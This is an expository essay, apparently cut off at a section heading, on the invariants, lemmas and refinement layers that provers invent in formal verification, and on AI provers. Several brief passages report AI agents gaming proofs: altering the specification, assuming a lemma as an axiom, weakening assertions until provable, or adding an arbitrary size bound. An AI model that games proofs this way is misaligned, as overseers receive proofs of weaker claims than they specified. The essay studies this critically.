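# Invariants, lemmas and refinement layers as specification work inside formal proofs

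## What a prover is given and what it has to invent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what it should. Besides the program, it needs a specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do, and a proof that every possible run of the program meets the specification, in steps small enough for a computer to check. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a good deal of cryptographic code this way, but the work of writing the proofs long kept the method out of ordinary software.

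The specification is almost never enough to build the proof from. The prover, human or machine, has to devise further statements about the program, often far more than the specification contains. Each describes what some part of the program does, so the prover is also writing specifications. The top-level specification is the formal statement of what the system must do, which the finished proof is about and users rely on. An intermediate specification is any statement or model that the prover devises while building the proof.

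### Contracts, proofs and checkers

The specification of a single procedure is usually a contract: a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that the code then guarantees. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, starts with a procedure that computes the absolute value of x, with the postcondition that the result is never negative. The code is correct and satisfies this contract, but so would a procedure that always returns 0. Dafny checks each call using only the contract, not the body of the called procedure, so it cannot prove in the calling code that the absolute value of 3 is 3 unless the contract also states that the result equals x or −x. A specification can also be a program. The guide defines the Fibonacci numbers with a short recursive function that is very slow to run, then proves that a fast loop computes the same numbers.

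Tools for this work fall into two families. In an interactive prover, such as Lean, Isabelle, Rocq or F*, the user builds the proof piece by piece while the tool displays what remains to be shown. A proof checker, which is a small trusted program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. The reference manual for Lean describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs. Users generate most proof steps with helper programs called tactics, and a bug in a tactic does not affect soundness because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

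In annotation-based verifiers such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Frama-C (for C), the programmer writes contracts and other annotations into the code, and the tool turns code and annotations into logical formulas for an automatic solver. Dafny relies on the solver Z3, while Frama-C can use several, including Alt-Ergo. When the solver succeeds, the programmer has written no proof steps. However, the user normally has to trust the solver, which is a much larger program than a proof assistant's kernel. The line between these verifiers and proof assistants is not sharp, since F\* proofs use a solver as well as tactics (Swamy, Martínez and Rastogi, 2024, *Proof-Oriented Programming in F\**).

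### A loop that its contract cannot prove

The following program adds up the first n entries of an array a, whose entries are a[0], a[1] and so on.

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The program's precondition is that n is at least 0 and that a has at least n entries. Its postcondition is that s = a[0] + a[1] + … + a[n−1] when the program ends, where an empty sum is 0. The integers are unbounded, so s cannot overflow.

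This program is very simple, and examples like it are about as old as program verification. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, used a summing loop of this kind as the first worked example, and Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, has run Floyd's version through Why3, a modern verifier. Even so, a verifier given only the program and its contract will reject it.

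The contract covers every n, so the number of rounds has no bound and a tool cannot follow them one by one, as it could for a fixed n such as 3. Dafny and similar tools instead analyse a single round in general terms. For the variables that the loop changes, they keep only the facts that the loop condition has failed and that any property the programmer declared to hold in every round still holds. Here the programmer declared none, so the only remaining fact is that i is not less than n, which is compatible with n = 3, i = 50 and s = −8. The program can never reach that state, but the verifier has no fact that excludes it, so it cannot prove the postcondition.

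Dafny's guide gives two main causes for a verification error: the specification may be inconsistent with the code, or the tool may be unable to find the proof. The guide warns that these can be difficult to tell apart. Verification of the summing loop fails for the second reason. The program and contract are correct, but the proof lacks a fact about the middle of the run, namely that s is always the sum of the first i entries and that i never passes n. A stronger contract would not supply this fact, because a contract covers only the start and end of the run.

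Verus' *Loops and invariants* explains that Verus by default checks a loop as if it were a separate function, so even the preconditions of the surrounding function are unavailable inside the loop until the programmer repeats them there. Interactive provers also require the missing fact, because a proof by induction on the number of rounds has to state what s is after i rounds.

In Floyd's scheme, the programmer would attach a statement to each entrance of the program and to one point in each innermost loop, and a machine would fill in the rest and attempt the proof. Annotation-based verifiers still work roughly this way. Course notes from the University of Maryland describe finding the assertions for a Dafny proof as almost mechanical, except for loop invariants. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) treats the need to supply such annotations as a barrier to adoption, because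 most software developers have never encountered the logic behind them.

The fact missing from the summing loop is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step of a loop or a system preserves. A prover may also need lemmas, statements proved separately for use in a larger proof. Large systems often also need refinement layers, which are models between the top-level specification and the code. Each layer comes with a proof that the more abstract model allows everything the more detailed one can do.

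In a small example from F*'s *Getting Started*, an AI system does the inventing. The user asks a coding agent for a function that reverses a list and a proof that reversing twice gives back the original. The agent returns 43 lines, at a cost of about 33 cents. Besides the requested theorem, the file has two lemmas that the user never mentioned. One relates the reversal to the partial result that the function carries as it works, much as the loop's missing fact does for s. The other concerns the reversal of two lists joined end to end.

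Fermat's Last Theorem is at the other extreme. It is mathematics, not software, but it gives an idea of how much a prover may have to invent relative to what it is given. The theorem fits on one line, while Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas in the Lean proof that its Claude models produced in 2026.

### The proposal: people specify, AI systems prove

For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of this inventing, and it took an enormous amount of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the seL4 operating system kernel as an example. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of code. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs cost less than this much proof work.

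In December 2025, Kleppmann made the clearest case for having people write specifications and machines write proofs. Language models were becoming good at writing proofs, and Kleppmann expected the process to become fully automatic within a few years. Their unreliability is a serious defect when they write ordinary code, but it hardly matters for proofs, because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. People would still have to define the specification correctly, which Kleppmann grants takes expertise and careful thought but calls "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". Once the proof exists, nobody would need to look at the code, just as nobody looks at the machine code that a compiler produces.

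Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reaches much the same conclusion, and proposes using powerful neural networks to write verified software instead of deploying the networks themselves. A person writes the formal specification, an AI system writes both the program and the proof, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python checks the proof, which is easy even though finding it may be very hard. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, trusts only a kernel of a few thousand lines and treats everything else, including the AI system, as untrusted. De Moura created Lean and so has a stake, but the reasoning would apply to any prover with a small kernel. These proposals go a step beyond Floyd, whose programmer still had to annotate the loops.

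Kleppmann was quickly proved right about cost. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents wrote all the proofs for a verified OCaml garbage collector, more than 100,000 lines including F* and its companion language Pulse. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proves security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports the size of that result in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. AI provers, meaning language models or agents that write proofs for a proof checker, are now ordinary tools.

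The checker is not an obvious weak point either, although Kleppmann somewhat overstates the case by calling it verified. For Lean, Carneiro (2024) proved only parts of the kernel correct in *Lean4Lean*. But Lean also has several independent kernels, written in different programming languages, and as Lean (2026) points out, disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch alone.

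Distrust of the machine is therefore a poor objection to the proposal. A better one starts from the comparison between writing a specification and writing a proof, in which the two are separate jobs and the specification is complete before the proof begins. Whether they are separate depends on three questions, which may have different answers.

Kleppmann's view is that a person doesn't have to read the invented statements to trust the result. The Fermat proof is the strongest example in favor of this view. Anthropic had a program confirm that the final theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's standard mathematical library, and had Lean check that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. A reader who accepts those two results has little reason to read the proof's half a million lemmas.

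Software specifications are rarely so well known. Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel settles only the first. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) adds that a proof about a model of a program is worth little if the model misrepresents the program. Even the list example needs some care. F*'s developers point out that a function that returns its input unchanged also gives back the original list when applied twice, so it would satisfy the theorem without reversing anything. A person therefore has to read more than the theorem. No checker can vouch for the trusted statement, which consists of the top-level specification, the definitions it uses, the axioms and the assumptions.

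In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026), who has a doctorate in the field, set out to write only the specifications and a few types for a small SAT solver, leaving the code and the proofs to an agent. (A SAT solver determines whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes it true.) The solver's own specification was simple, but the main invariant needed to prove it ran to about 50 lines, and Spiwack at first left parts out. The agent would spend a long time proving each version, or failing to, before Spiwack tried again. Spiwack judged the whole process considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but slower than writing just the program.

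This was one small project, as Spiwack admits, and a different arrangement might have left the invariant to the agent too. De Moura reports that for simpler distributed protocols, Claude Code can infer most of the required invariants within minutes. Still, Spiwack had planned to specify only what a SAT solver should do, and found that most of the specification work concerned how this one worked internally.

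If a prover cannot finish without changing the top-level specification, either the person who wrote it has to return to it during the proof or the prover changes it alone. Spiwack's agent sometimes altered the specification, and sometimes assumed a lemma as an axiom instead of proving it. A less flagrant case is de Moura's main example, in which an AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, provided the data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte). Nothing in the purpose of a compression library calls for that limit. The agent picked a bound that was sufficient to complete the proof. De Moura calls the precondition an artifact that a human engineer would likely remove, and he may well be right, but for now the theorem doesn't cover larger files. He also says that one benefit of attempting a proof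 is that it can show that a specification needs revision, which is hard to reconcile with people finishing the specification before the proof begins.

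## Invariants for loops and protocols

The fact missing from the summing loop is "s is the sum of the first i entries, and i is between 0 and n". A verifier accepts such a statement as a loop invariant, and can finish the proof with it, if it passes three tests. They come from the logic of programs that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, give them under the names initiation, consecution and sufficiency. In plainer words:

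- Entry: the invariant holds when the program reaches the loop.
- Preservation: if the invariant and the loop condition both hold before a round, the invariant holds after it.
- Sufficiency: if the invariant holds and the loop condition has failed, the postcondition holds.

On entry to the summing loop, s and i are both 0. The invariant holds because the sum of no entries is 0, and i lies between 0 and n since n is at least 0 by the precondition. To see that each round preserves the invariant, suppose that s is the sum of the first i entries and that i is less than n. The round adds the next entry, a[i], to s and then adds 1 to i, so s is again the sum of the first i entries. The new i is at most n because the old one was less than n. When the loop ends, i is at least n, and by the invariant it is also at most n. Therefore i = n, and s is the sum of the first n entries, as the postcondition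 requires. These three checks cover every n because none of them depends on how many rounds have run.

If the programmer leaves out the bounds on i and keeps only the part about s, sufficiency fails. At the end of the loop, the verifier can show only that i is at least n. This allows a state with n = 3, i = 5 and s equal to the sum of the first five entries, since the precondition lets a have more than n entries. The upper bound excludes this state. Without the lower bound, the verifier cannot show that a[i] is an entry of the array.

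The bound 0 ≤ i ≤ n alone is too weak an invariant. It holds on entry and is preserved, but it does not constrain s. Replacing i ≤ n with i < n makes the invariant too strong. This is an easy mistake because i is less than n whenever the loop body starts, but the invariant must also hold after the last iteration, when i equals n, so preservation fails there. If n is 0, entry fails as well.

A more awkward candidate is "i is between 0 and n, and if i = n, then s is the sum of the first n entries". This is true in every round of every run and implies the postcondition, but the loop body does not preserve it. Suppose n = 3, i = 2 and s = −8, and the first two entries do not sum to −8. The candidate holds in this state because it restricts s only when i is 3, but one more round makes i equal to 3 and leaves the wrong sum in s. The program never reaches this state, but the candidate does not exclude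 it. A property is inductive if assuming it before a step is enough to prove it after the step, without further facts about earlier steps, so this candidate is true but not inductive.

Several quite different invariants may pass all three tests. Pinto and colleagues use a program that starts with x = 0 and y = 100 and, as long as y is positive, adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. The goal is to show that x is greater than y at the end. The invariant 5x + 3y = 300 is enough to prove this. Each round adds 15 to the left side and subtracts 15 from it, so the equation still holds at the end, and once y is 0 or less, x must be at least 60. UAutomizer, a verifier that searches for invariants automatically, found a formula of 603 characters with 21 separate cases. A far weaker invariant also works: either x is positive, or x is 0 and y is 100. It records almost nothing of what the loop does, but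 the proof only requires x to be positive once y is 0 or less. An invariant therefore specifies the loop for the purpose of one particular proof, and a reader may learn a lot or very little from it about what the loop computes.

The three tests also do not check termination. A loop that never ends satisfies every contract in this sense, because it never reaches a state in which the postcondition could be false. Verifiers such as Dafny handle termination separately, using a quantity that shrinks in every round and cannot shrink forever, such as n − i for the summing loop.

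### The lock server

A server or a network protocol has no last round, so sufficiency means that the invariant must imply the safety goal in every state (Howell and Kapritsos, 2022, course slides for *Formal Verification of Systems Software*). Every kind of step the system can take, including the arrival of any message, must preserve the invariant.

*Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) uses a small lock server to introduce its framework for verifying distributed systems. Many clients share one lock. The server keeps a queue of clients, and the lock belongs to the client at the head. When a client requests the lock, the server adds it to the queue and sends it a grant message once it reaches the head. The client sets a flag to true when the grant arrives. To release the lock, the client sets the flag back to false and sends a release message. The server then removes the head of the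 queue and sends a grant to the next client. The network may reorder messages, but it does not lose or duplicate them.

The top-level specification is mutual exclusion, which means that no two clients hold the lock at the same time. In the system's state, this means at most one flag is true. This goal holds at the start and trivially implies itself, but it is not inductive. In a state where client 1 holds the lock and a grant message is on its way to client 2, only one flag is true, so the goal holds. When the message arrives, two flags are true and the goal fails. The real server would never have sent that grant, but the goal alone does not rule out this state, just as the awkward candidate for the summing loop did not rule out s = −8.

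The prover might begin the repair by requiring that grants in flight go only to the client at the head of the queue, and that a client whose flag is true is also at the head. Another bad state then turns up, with a release message in flight from a client whose flag is still true. When the message arrives, the server will remove this client from the queue and send a grant to the next one, although the first still holds the lock. Release messages therefore need a condition too. Two release messages from the same client would also cause trouble, since the later arrival would remove somebody else from the queue. The invariant that Wilcox and colleagues settled on has four parts:

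- a client whose flag is true is at the head of the queue;
- every grant message in flight is for the client at the head of the queue, and that client's flag is false;
- every release message in flight is from the client at the head of the queue, and that client's flag is false;
- at most one grant or release message is in flight.

Mutual exclusion follows because a queue has only one head. The conditions on messages keep the claim about the head true from one step to the next. The proof that the invariant is inductive and implies the goal takes about 500 lines.

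The specification covers only the grants and releases that an outside observer can see, not the queue or the messages between client and server. To prove it, Wilcox and colleagues had to describe the protocol more fully, including its assumption that the network never delivers a release message twice. If the network could do so, the limit of one message in flight would fail. The server could then make a real error, because the second copy might arrive after the client had taken the lock again and release it a second time. A programmer could redesign the messages to prevent this, but would then have to find a new inductive invariant and write another proof. Wilcox and colleagues avoid this work with a general transformation, proved correct once, that adds sequence numbers to messages and ignores repeats.

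Tools can at least identify the step that breaks a candidate invariant. In the *client server example* from the tutorial for Ivy, a protocol verifier, the candidate holds at the start and still holds after a client disconnects, but fails when a client connects. According to the tutorial, the candidate may well be true, but it is not inductive.

Leslie Lamport, who designed the specification language TLA+, has argued that anyone who doesn't know an algorithm's inductive invariant doesn't completely understand why the algorithm works. The blog post *inductive invariants* (2018) goes through Lamport's example. Processes are arranged in a ring, each with variables x and y, where x starts at 0. Each process sets its x to 1, copies its neighbor's x into its y, and stops. When all have stopped, at least one y is 1. A suitable invariant is that every process past its first assignment has x = 1, and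 that if all have stopped, some y is 1. It is inductive because the last process to finish copies from a neighbor that has already set its x. This invariant explains why the algorithm works. But the formula with 21 cases for x and y is also an inductive invariant and explains next to nothing, so a prover can have an inductive invariant without understanding why the algorithm works.

### Ninety invariants for Raft

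Raft keeps copies of a program in step across several machines, even when machines crash and messages get lost. The machines elect a leader for a period called a term. The leader adds each client command to a log and sends it to the others, and the machines can safely execute the command once a majority has it. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, verified an implementation using Verdi. The code has 530 lines and the proof 50,000, or about 94 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The proof contains 90 invariants. About 85 concern the system's internal state, and the rest relate that state to what clients see.

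Clients rely on linearizability. Roughly, once the cluster has answered a command, every command issued afterwards must reflect its effect, as it would on a single machine. Woos and colleagues derived this from state machine safety, which requires all copies to execute the same commands in the same order. Most of the 90 invariants serve to prove state machine safety, and they depend on one another a good deal. Leader election and command execution are connected, for example, because a new leader must already have every entry that earlier leaders committed. Proving a claim about the logs therefore also requires claims about votes.

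Some of the invariants could not be expressed with the data that the program stores, so the proof required new data as well as statements about it. A machine needs to remember only its vote in the current term. To prove that a term has at most one leader, Woos and colleagues added a record of every vote that each machine has ever cast. Two leaders in the same term would each need votes from a majority, and any two majorities share at least one machine, so that machine would have had to vote for both. Such records, which verification researchers call ghost variables, appear in the proof but not in the running program.

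Woos and colleagues developed the 90 invariants gradually. They began by translating a proof they had on paper. When they got stuck on a detail the plan had overlooked, they changed definitions and theorem statements and reworked every proof that no longer held. They report that this reworking took most of the effort, and that invariants also took up most of the work on seL4.

### What theory allows

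Stephen Cook proved in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (1978) that every correct loop has a suitable invariant, provided the assertion language is expressive enough. This invariant is the set of all states in which the program can reach the test of the loop condition. It holds on entry, every iteration preserves it, and if the contract is true, no state in the set can end the loop with a wrong answer. Whole-number arithmetic with addition and multiplication can describe this set, because a single number can encode the entire history of a run. Logicians call the theorem relative completeness because it assumes that the prover can settle any arithmetical statement that comes up, which no fixed list of axioms makes possible.

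This is less helpful than it sounds. An invariant such as "some run of the loop leads to these values" only restates the program, and proving that it is sufficient is as hard as the original problem.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every correct loop and report failure for every incorrect one. A loop satisfies the postcondition "false" exactly when it never ends, so such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in 1936.

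Simplifying the language of assertions doesn't avoid this problem, because in any language where a computer can always decide the three tests, some correct loops have no suitable invariant. If every correct loop had one, a tool could try one formula after another while also running the program on more and more inputs to look for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would solve the halting problem.

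*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) finds that earlier tools for protocols either restrict how users may model the protocol, so that checking stays decidable, or need experts to supply templates. Without such tools, an expert often needs weeks or months to find a protocol's invariant.

The simplest way to search for an invariant is to filter candidates. The tool starts with a pool of simple statements, which may come from templates or from watching test runs. It deletes every statement that fails on entry, or that a round can make false while all the others hold, and repeats this until no more can be deleted. For the summing loop, if the pool is 0 ≤ i, i ≤ n, i < n, s ≥ 0 and "s is the sum of the first i entries", the tool would delete i < n and, because entries can be negative, s ≥ 0. The remaining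 three statements together are the invariant. The method works only if the pool includes the statement about the sum.

Interpolation needs no pool because it derives candidate invariants from a proof. The tool first proves that no violation occurs within a fixed number of rounds, say five. It then splits the run in two and extracts from the proof a formula that is true at the split and rules out a violation in the remaining rounds. The formula may also hold for longer runs, so the tool tries it as an invariant.

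A third method, IC3, works backwards from the goal, much as the prover did with the lock server. It uses a solver to find a state in which the goal holds but one step could violate it, such as client 1 holding the lock with a grant on its way to client 2. Then it looks for a predecessor of that state, and so on backwards. If this leads to the initial state, the system has a real bug. Otherwise the tool adds a condition that excludes the bad state, preferably along with many similar ones. More exactly, IC3 keeps a series of conditions, each of which covers at least the states the system can reach within a certain number of steps. When two neighboring conditions become identical, the tool has an inductive invariant.

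### Invariants from language models

A language model can propose candidate invariants that no template contains, and the verifier checks them like any others. A wrong invariant wastes time but cannot make a false contract provable. Several studies from 2026 measure how good the proposals are.

In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 630 C programs, each with at least one assertion to prove, and asked 15 openly available models to add the contracts and loop invariants that Frama-C would need. They took 360 of the programs from a 2025 verification competition to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. On these newer programs, models that reason before answering succeeded in about 10% of single attempts on average, and the other models in 3%. With 32 attempts per program, the reasoning models solved 38%.

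These figures exclude answers in which the model had changed the program or the assertion. Excluding them lowered measured accuracy by about 20% in relative terms. For reasoning models on the older programs, for example, the success rate dropped from 38% to 31%. Some models weakened the assertion until it was provable, but not all of the changes were attempts to cheat. One model only turned a global variable into a macro, which made no difference to the result.

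Xu and colleagues also report that wrong or missing loop invariants were the most common error, but their counting method makes this less certain. They compared the text of each failed answer with a reference solution and treated reference statements without a close match as missing. Since invariants are not unique, a correct invariant in a different form would count as two errors, one for the missing statement and one for the extra one.

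Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, counted errors more carefully and got a very different proportion. VeriFast, a verifier for C, requires many small annotations to track which parts of memory a function may use. Three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, annotated 303 functions. Overall, 31.4% of the outputs passed verification, compared with only 11.4% for functions with loops. Fan and colleagues then repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and classified the 1,652 errors they had to fix. Only 61 of these, less than 4%, were in loop invariants.

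The two findings are compatible. Only 39 of the 303 functions were in the loop category, whereas nearly all 303 needed memory annotations, so there were few opportunities for a wrong invariant. The errors in invariants also tended to be more serious. Fan and colleagues separated logic errors from syntax errors and from missing annotations that VeriFast needs although the logic is sound without them. Logic errors made up 6% of all errors but 41% of those in loop invariants (25 of 61). Some invariants were too weak and others too strong. In one case, a loop filled an array with ten zeros, but the model's invariant stated only that the array had ten entries. The corrected invariant adds that the first i entries are zero, which is the same kind of statement as the one about the sum of the first i entries.

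Neither study is a good guide to what AI provers can do at the end of 2026. The models are old, and Fan and colleagues gave them no chance to respond to the verifier's error messages. Xu and colleagues tested such feedback in one set-up. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 57.5% of the newer programs in five rounds with feedback, compared with 25.8% in five independent attempts. The agents that wrote the proofs for the OCaml garbage collector also worked from verifier feedback, over many more rounds.

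An invariant can also be correct without helping the verifier. Pinto and colleagues tested models on InvBench, a benchmark of C programs, and measured whether a proposed invariant made the verifier UAutomizer faster than running it alone. On the 123 harder programs, GPT-5.2 gave a correct invariant 72% of the time but made UAutomizer faster only 37% of the time. UAutomizer alone ran out of time on 20 of these programs, and no run with a model's invariants settled more than four of them.

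In their main experiment, Pinto and colleagues trained models on UAutomizer's own invariants. The models did not reliably improve, and the smallest one got worse, falling from 28.5% correct to 18.7%. The researchers then had another language model rewrite the invariants in a compact form that a person could also read, and kept only rewrites that the verifier confirmed. The 21 cases, which had been good enough for the verifier, became 5x + 3y = 300. Trained on these rewrites, a model with 4 billion parameters went from 23% correct to 44%.

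For protocols, Cao and colleagues compared asking a model for the whole invariant with asking for one piece at a time. One example was two-phase commit, in which a coordinator tells all nodes to commit a transaction if every node has voted yes and to abort otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 44 complete invariants, each with 13 to 26 clauses, before time ran out. Many clauses were right, but the model kept adding some that were too strong. One was that an abort signal goes out only if some node has not voted yes. In the protocol as modeled, however, a node can vote yes and then crash, after which the coordinator aborts. When the check failed, the feedback showed only that something in the conjunction was wrong, and the model went back and forth between variants.

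IC3Syn lets the IC3 procedure run the search and calls a language model only for clauses that exclude particular bad states. It checks each clause separately before using it. For two-phase commit, it needed two calls to the model and 171 seconds. IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols tested, while the same model asked directly found them for 23. With Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, IC3Syn found invariants for 27. The search covers only small instances of each protocol, so agents then proved, with little human help, that the invariants hold for any number of nodes.

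IC3PO, an older tool that uses no language model, solved 26 of the 29, more than Opus did alone. It was also often much faster. For one of the lock servers, IC3PO found an invariant of nine clauses in 2 seconds, compared with 90 seconds for IC3Syn and 106 for Opus alone. However, IC3PO accepts only protocols written in a restricted logic, and it failed on the three hardest. One of these was a protocol for changing the membership of a MongoDB cluster, which IC3Syn solved in 75 minutes with an invariant of 16 clauses.

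*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an agent, AI-GREEMENT, that designs new consensus protocols and then verifies them in Lean. Experts define the safety properties in advance, and the agent, which can draw on earlier proofs and reusable lemmas, devises the invariants for each protocol. This is close to the division of work Kleppmann proposed, but the agent also writes the Lean model of the protocol, and the safety theorem is about that model.

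## Lemmas and the statements an induction needs

Programs without loops can also have true goals that are too weak to prove by induction. Functional programs repeat work by recursion, and the usual way to prove something about a recursive function on lists is induction. The prover shows that the claim holds for the empty list, then that if it holds for a list, it still holds after an element is added to the front. The second step often fails even when the claim is true, and the prover then has to find a different claim.

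### Reversing a list

In the usual notation, [] is the empty list, x:xs is the list with first element x followed by the list xs, and ++ joins two lists end to end. The simplest definition of reversal moves the first element to the back:

```
rev([])   = []
rev(x:xs) = rev(xs) ++ [x]
```

This is slow on long lists because every ++ has to walk through the list on its left. A faster function keeps the part it has already reversed in a second argument:

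```
itrev([],   ys) = ys
itrev(x:xs, ys) = itrev(xs, x:ys)
```

itrev([1,2,3], []) calls itrev([2,3], [1]), which calls itrev([3], [2,1]), which calls itrev([], [3,2,1]), which returns [3,2,1]. The top-level specification is that itrev(xs, []) = rev(xs) for every list xs.

For the empty list, both sides are []. For the step, the prover assumes the induction hypothesis, itrev(xs, []) = rev(xs), and tries to show that itrev(x:xs, []) = rev(x:xs):

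```
left:   itrev(x:xs, []) = itrev(xs, [x])         definition of itrev
right:  rev(x:xs)       = rev(xs) ++ [x]         definition of rev
                        = itrev(xs, []) ++ [x]   induction hypothesis
```

It remains to show that itrev(xs, [x]) = itrev(xs, []) ++ [x]. This is true, but the induction hypothesis covers only calls whose second argument is empty, and after one step the second argument is [x]. The prover might try to prove this equation as a lemma, again by induction, but that attempt gets stuck on a call whose second argument has two elements, because the new hypothesis covers only one. A lemma for two elements leads to a call with three, and so on forever.

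The way out is a single statement about every possible second argument: for all ys, itrev(xs, ys) = rev(xs) ++ ys. If xs is empty, both sides are ys. The step now goes through:

```
itrev(x:xs, ys) = itrev(xs, x:ys)           definition of itrev
                = rev(xs) ++ (x:ys)         hypothesis, with x:ys for ys
                = rev(xs) ++ ([x] ++ ys)    definition of ++
                = (rev(xs) ++ [x]) ++ ys    ++ is associative
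                = rev(x:xs) ++ ys           definition of rev
```

Setting ys to [] gives itrev(xs, []) = rev(xs) ++ [], which is rev(xs).

Whoever writes the proof has to invent the right-hand side, rev(xs) ++ ys. It describes what itrev does with a partly reversed list, which the top-level specification never mentions. Mechanically generalizing the original goal by replacing [] with ys gives itrev(xs, ys) = rev(xs) instead, which is false whenever ys is non-empty. The lemma also has to be stated "for all ys", because with ys fixed the induction hypothesis would not apply to x:ys, and the second line would fail. The proof also uses two facts about ++: it is associative, and appending [] to a list leaves the list unchanged. Each needs its own induction, although most provers have both in their libraries.

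A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction because the prover gets to assume a stronger hypothesis in the induction step. The original goal was true but not inductive, like mutual exclusion for the lock server. The function itrev works like a loop, with one call per iteration, and rev(xs) ++ ys stays the same from one call to the next. The coding agent that reversed a list in F\* invented a lemma of this kind without being asked.

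A prover may need such a lemma even with the right loop invariant. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) gives a Dafny example that is almost the summing loop. Its specification defines the sum of a list recursively, as the first entry plus the sum of the rest. The loop adds entries from left to right and has the same invariant about the running total. Dafny cannot verify that a round preserves this invariant, because the definition only lets it split off the first entry of a sum, while the loop adds an entry at the end.

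The missing lemma is that the sum of a nonempty list equals the sum of all entries but the last, plus the last. For a single entry this is immediate. For a longer list a:rest, the sum is a + sum(rest) by definition. By the induction hypothesis, sum(rest) is the sum of rest without its last entry, plus that entry. The claim follows because a plus the sum of rest without its last entry is the sum of a:rest without its last entry.

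Another fix is to rewrite the specification so that the sum splits at the end, as the loop does. Wang and colleagues advise against this because a specification adapted to the code is harder to read and easier to get wrong. They would keep the most natural definition and leave the extra lemma to an AI prover. The two definitions of a sum are about equally readable, so the choice matters little in this example. For larger specifications the advice seems right, and lemmas let people make the top-level specification easy to read instead of shaping it to suit the proof.

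### Whether a proof can do without lemmas

Pure first-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", with no axioms about numbers or lists. Gerhard Gentzen proved in *Investigations into Logical Deduction* (1935) that a prover never strictly needs a lemma in this logic. His system has a rule called cut, which lets a prover conclude B from a proof of A and a proof of B that assumes A. The lemma A may look nothing like B. Gentzen showed how to turn any proof with cuts into a proof of the same theorem without them. Every formula in the new proof is a piece of the theorem, possibly with particular terms in place of its variables. A prover could therefore work only by taking the theorem apart, without inventing any lemmas.

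Removing the lemmas from a proof can make it much longer. Suppose the axioms state that 0 has some property and that if a number x has it, so does x + 1. The goal is to prove, without induction, that 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, has the property. A direct proof applies the second axiom more than a billion times. A prover with lemmas can first apply that axiom twice to show that if x has the property, so does x + 2. Applying this lemma twice gives the same claim for x + 4, applying that one twice gives x + 8, and the thirtieth lemma reaches the goal from 0 in one step. The whole proof takes about sixty steps. Removing the lemmas replaces each use of a lemma with a copy of its proof, so the length doubles at each of the thirty levels.

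Lemmas with more complicated logical structure shorten proofs far more. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found series of theorems whose proofs with lemmas lengthen only slowly from one theorem to the next, while the shortest proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of powers of two: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits. George Boolos gave a single example of the same effect in *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984). His inference has a short proof in an ordinary system with lemmas, but in the tree method that many logic textbooks teach, which has no cut rule, even the shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down. The tree method is complete, meaning that it can prove every valid inference, but it leaves out the use of conclusions already reached, which reasoning can't do without in practice.

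Induction makes lemmas harder to avoid, even in principle. A prover can show that itrev reverses a list of exactly three elements, or exactly a million, by unfolding the definition as in the run on [1,2,3], without induction or a lemma. A proof about all lists, however, has to apply induction to some formula, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Induction on the theorem itself fails. The formula that works contains a "for all ys" and a joined list, neither of which occurs in the theorem. To remove this formula, Gentzen's method would have to unfold the induction, and for a list of unknown length the unfolding never stops.

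Some theorems of arithmetic can be proved by induction only with a formula that has more alternations of "for all" and "there is" than the theorem itself. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that, for any limit on these alternations, some claim of the simple form "every number passes this test" can be proved by induction only with a formula that exceeds the limit. Logicians can recover a version of Gentzen's theorem by allowing infinite proofs with a separate case for every number, but no computer can go through all the cases.

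A lemma still adds nothing to what follows from the axioms, since a prover could replace each use of it with its proof. But the invented equation with ys would remain in the longer proof. Anyone who wants a proof of feasible length, or a proof by induction about all lists, has to come up with statements that the specification does not contain.

### The same theorem with different lemmas

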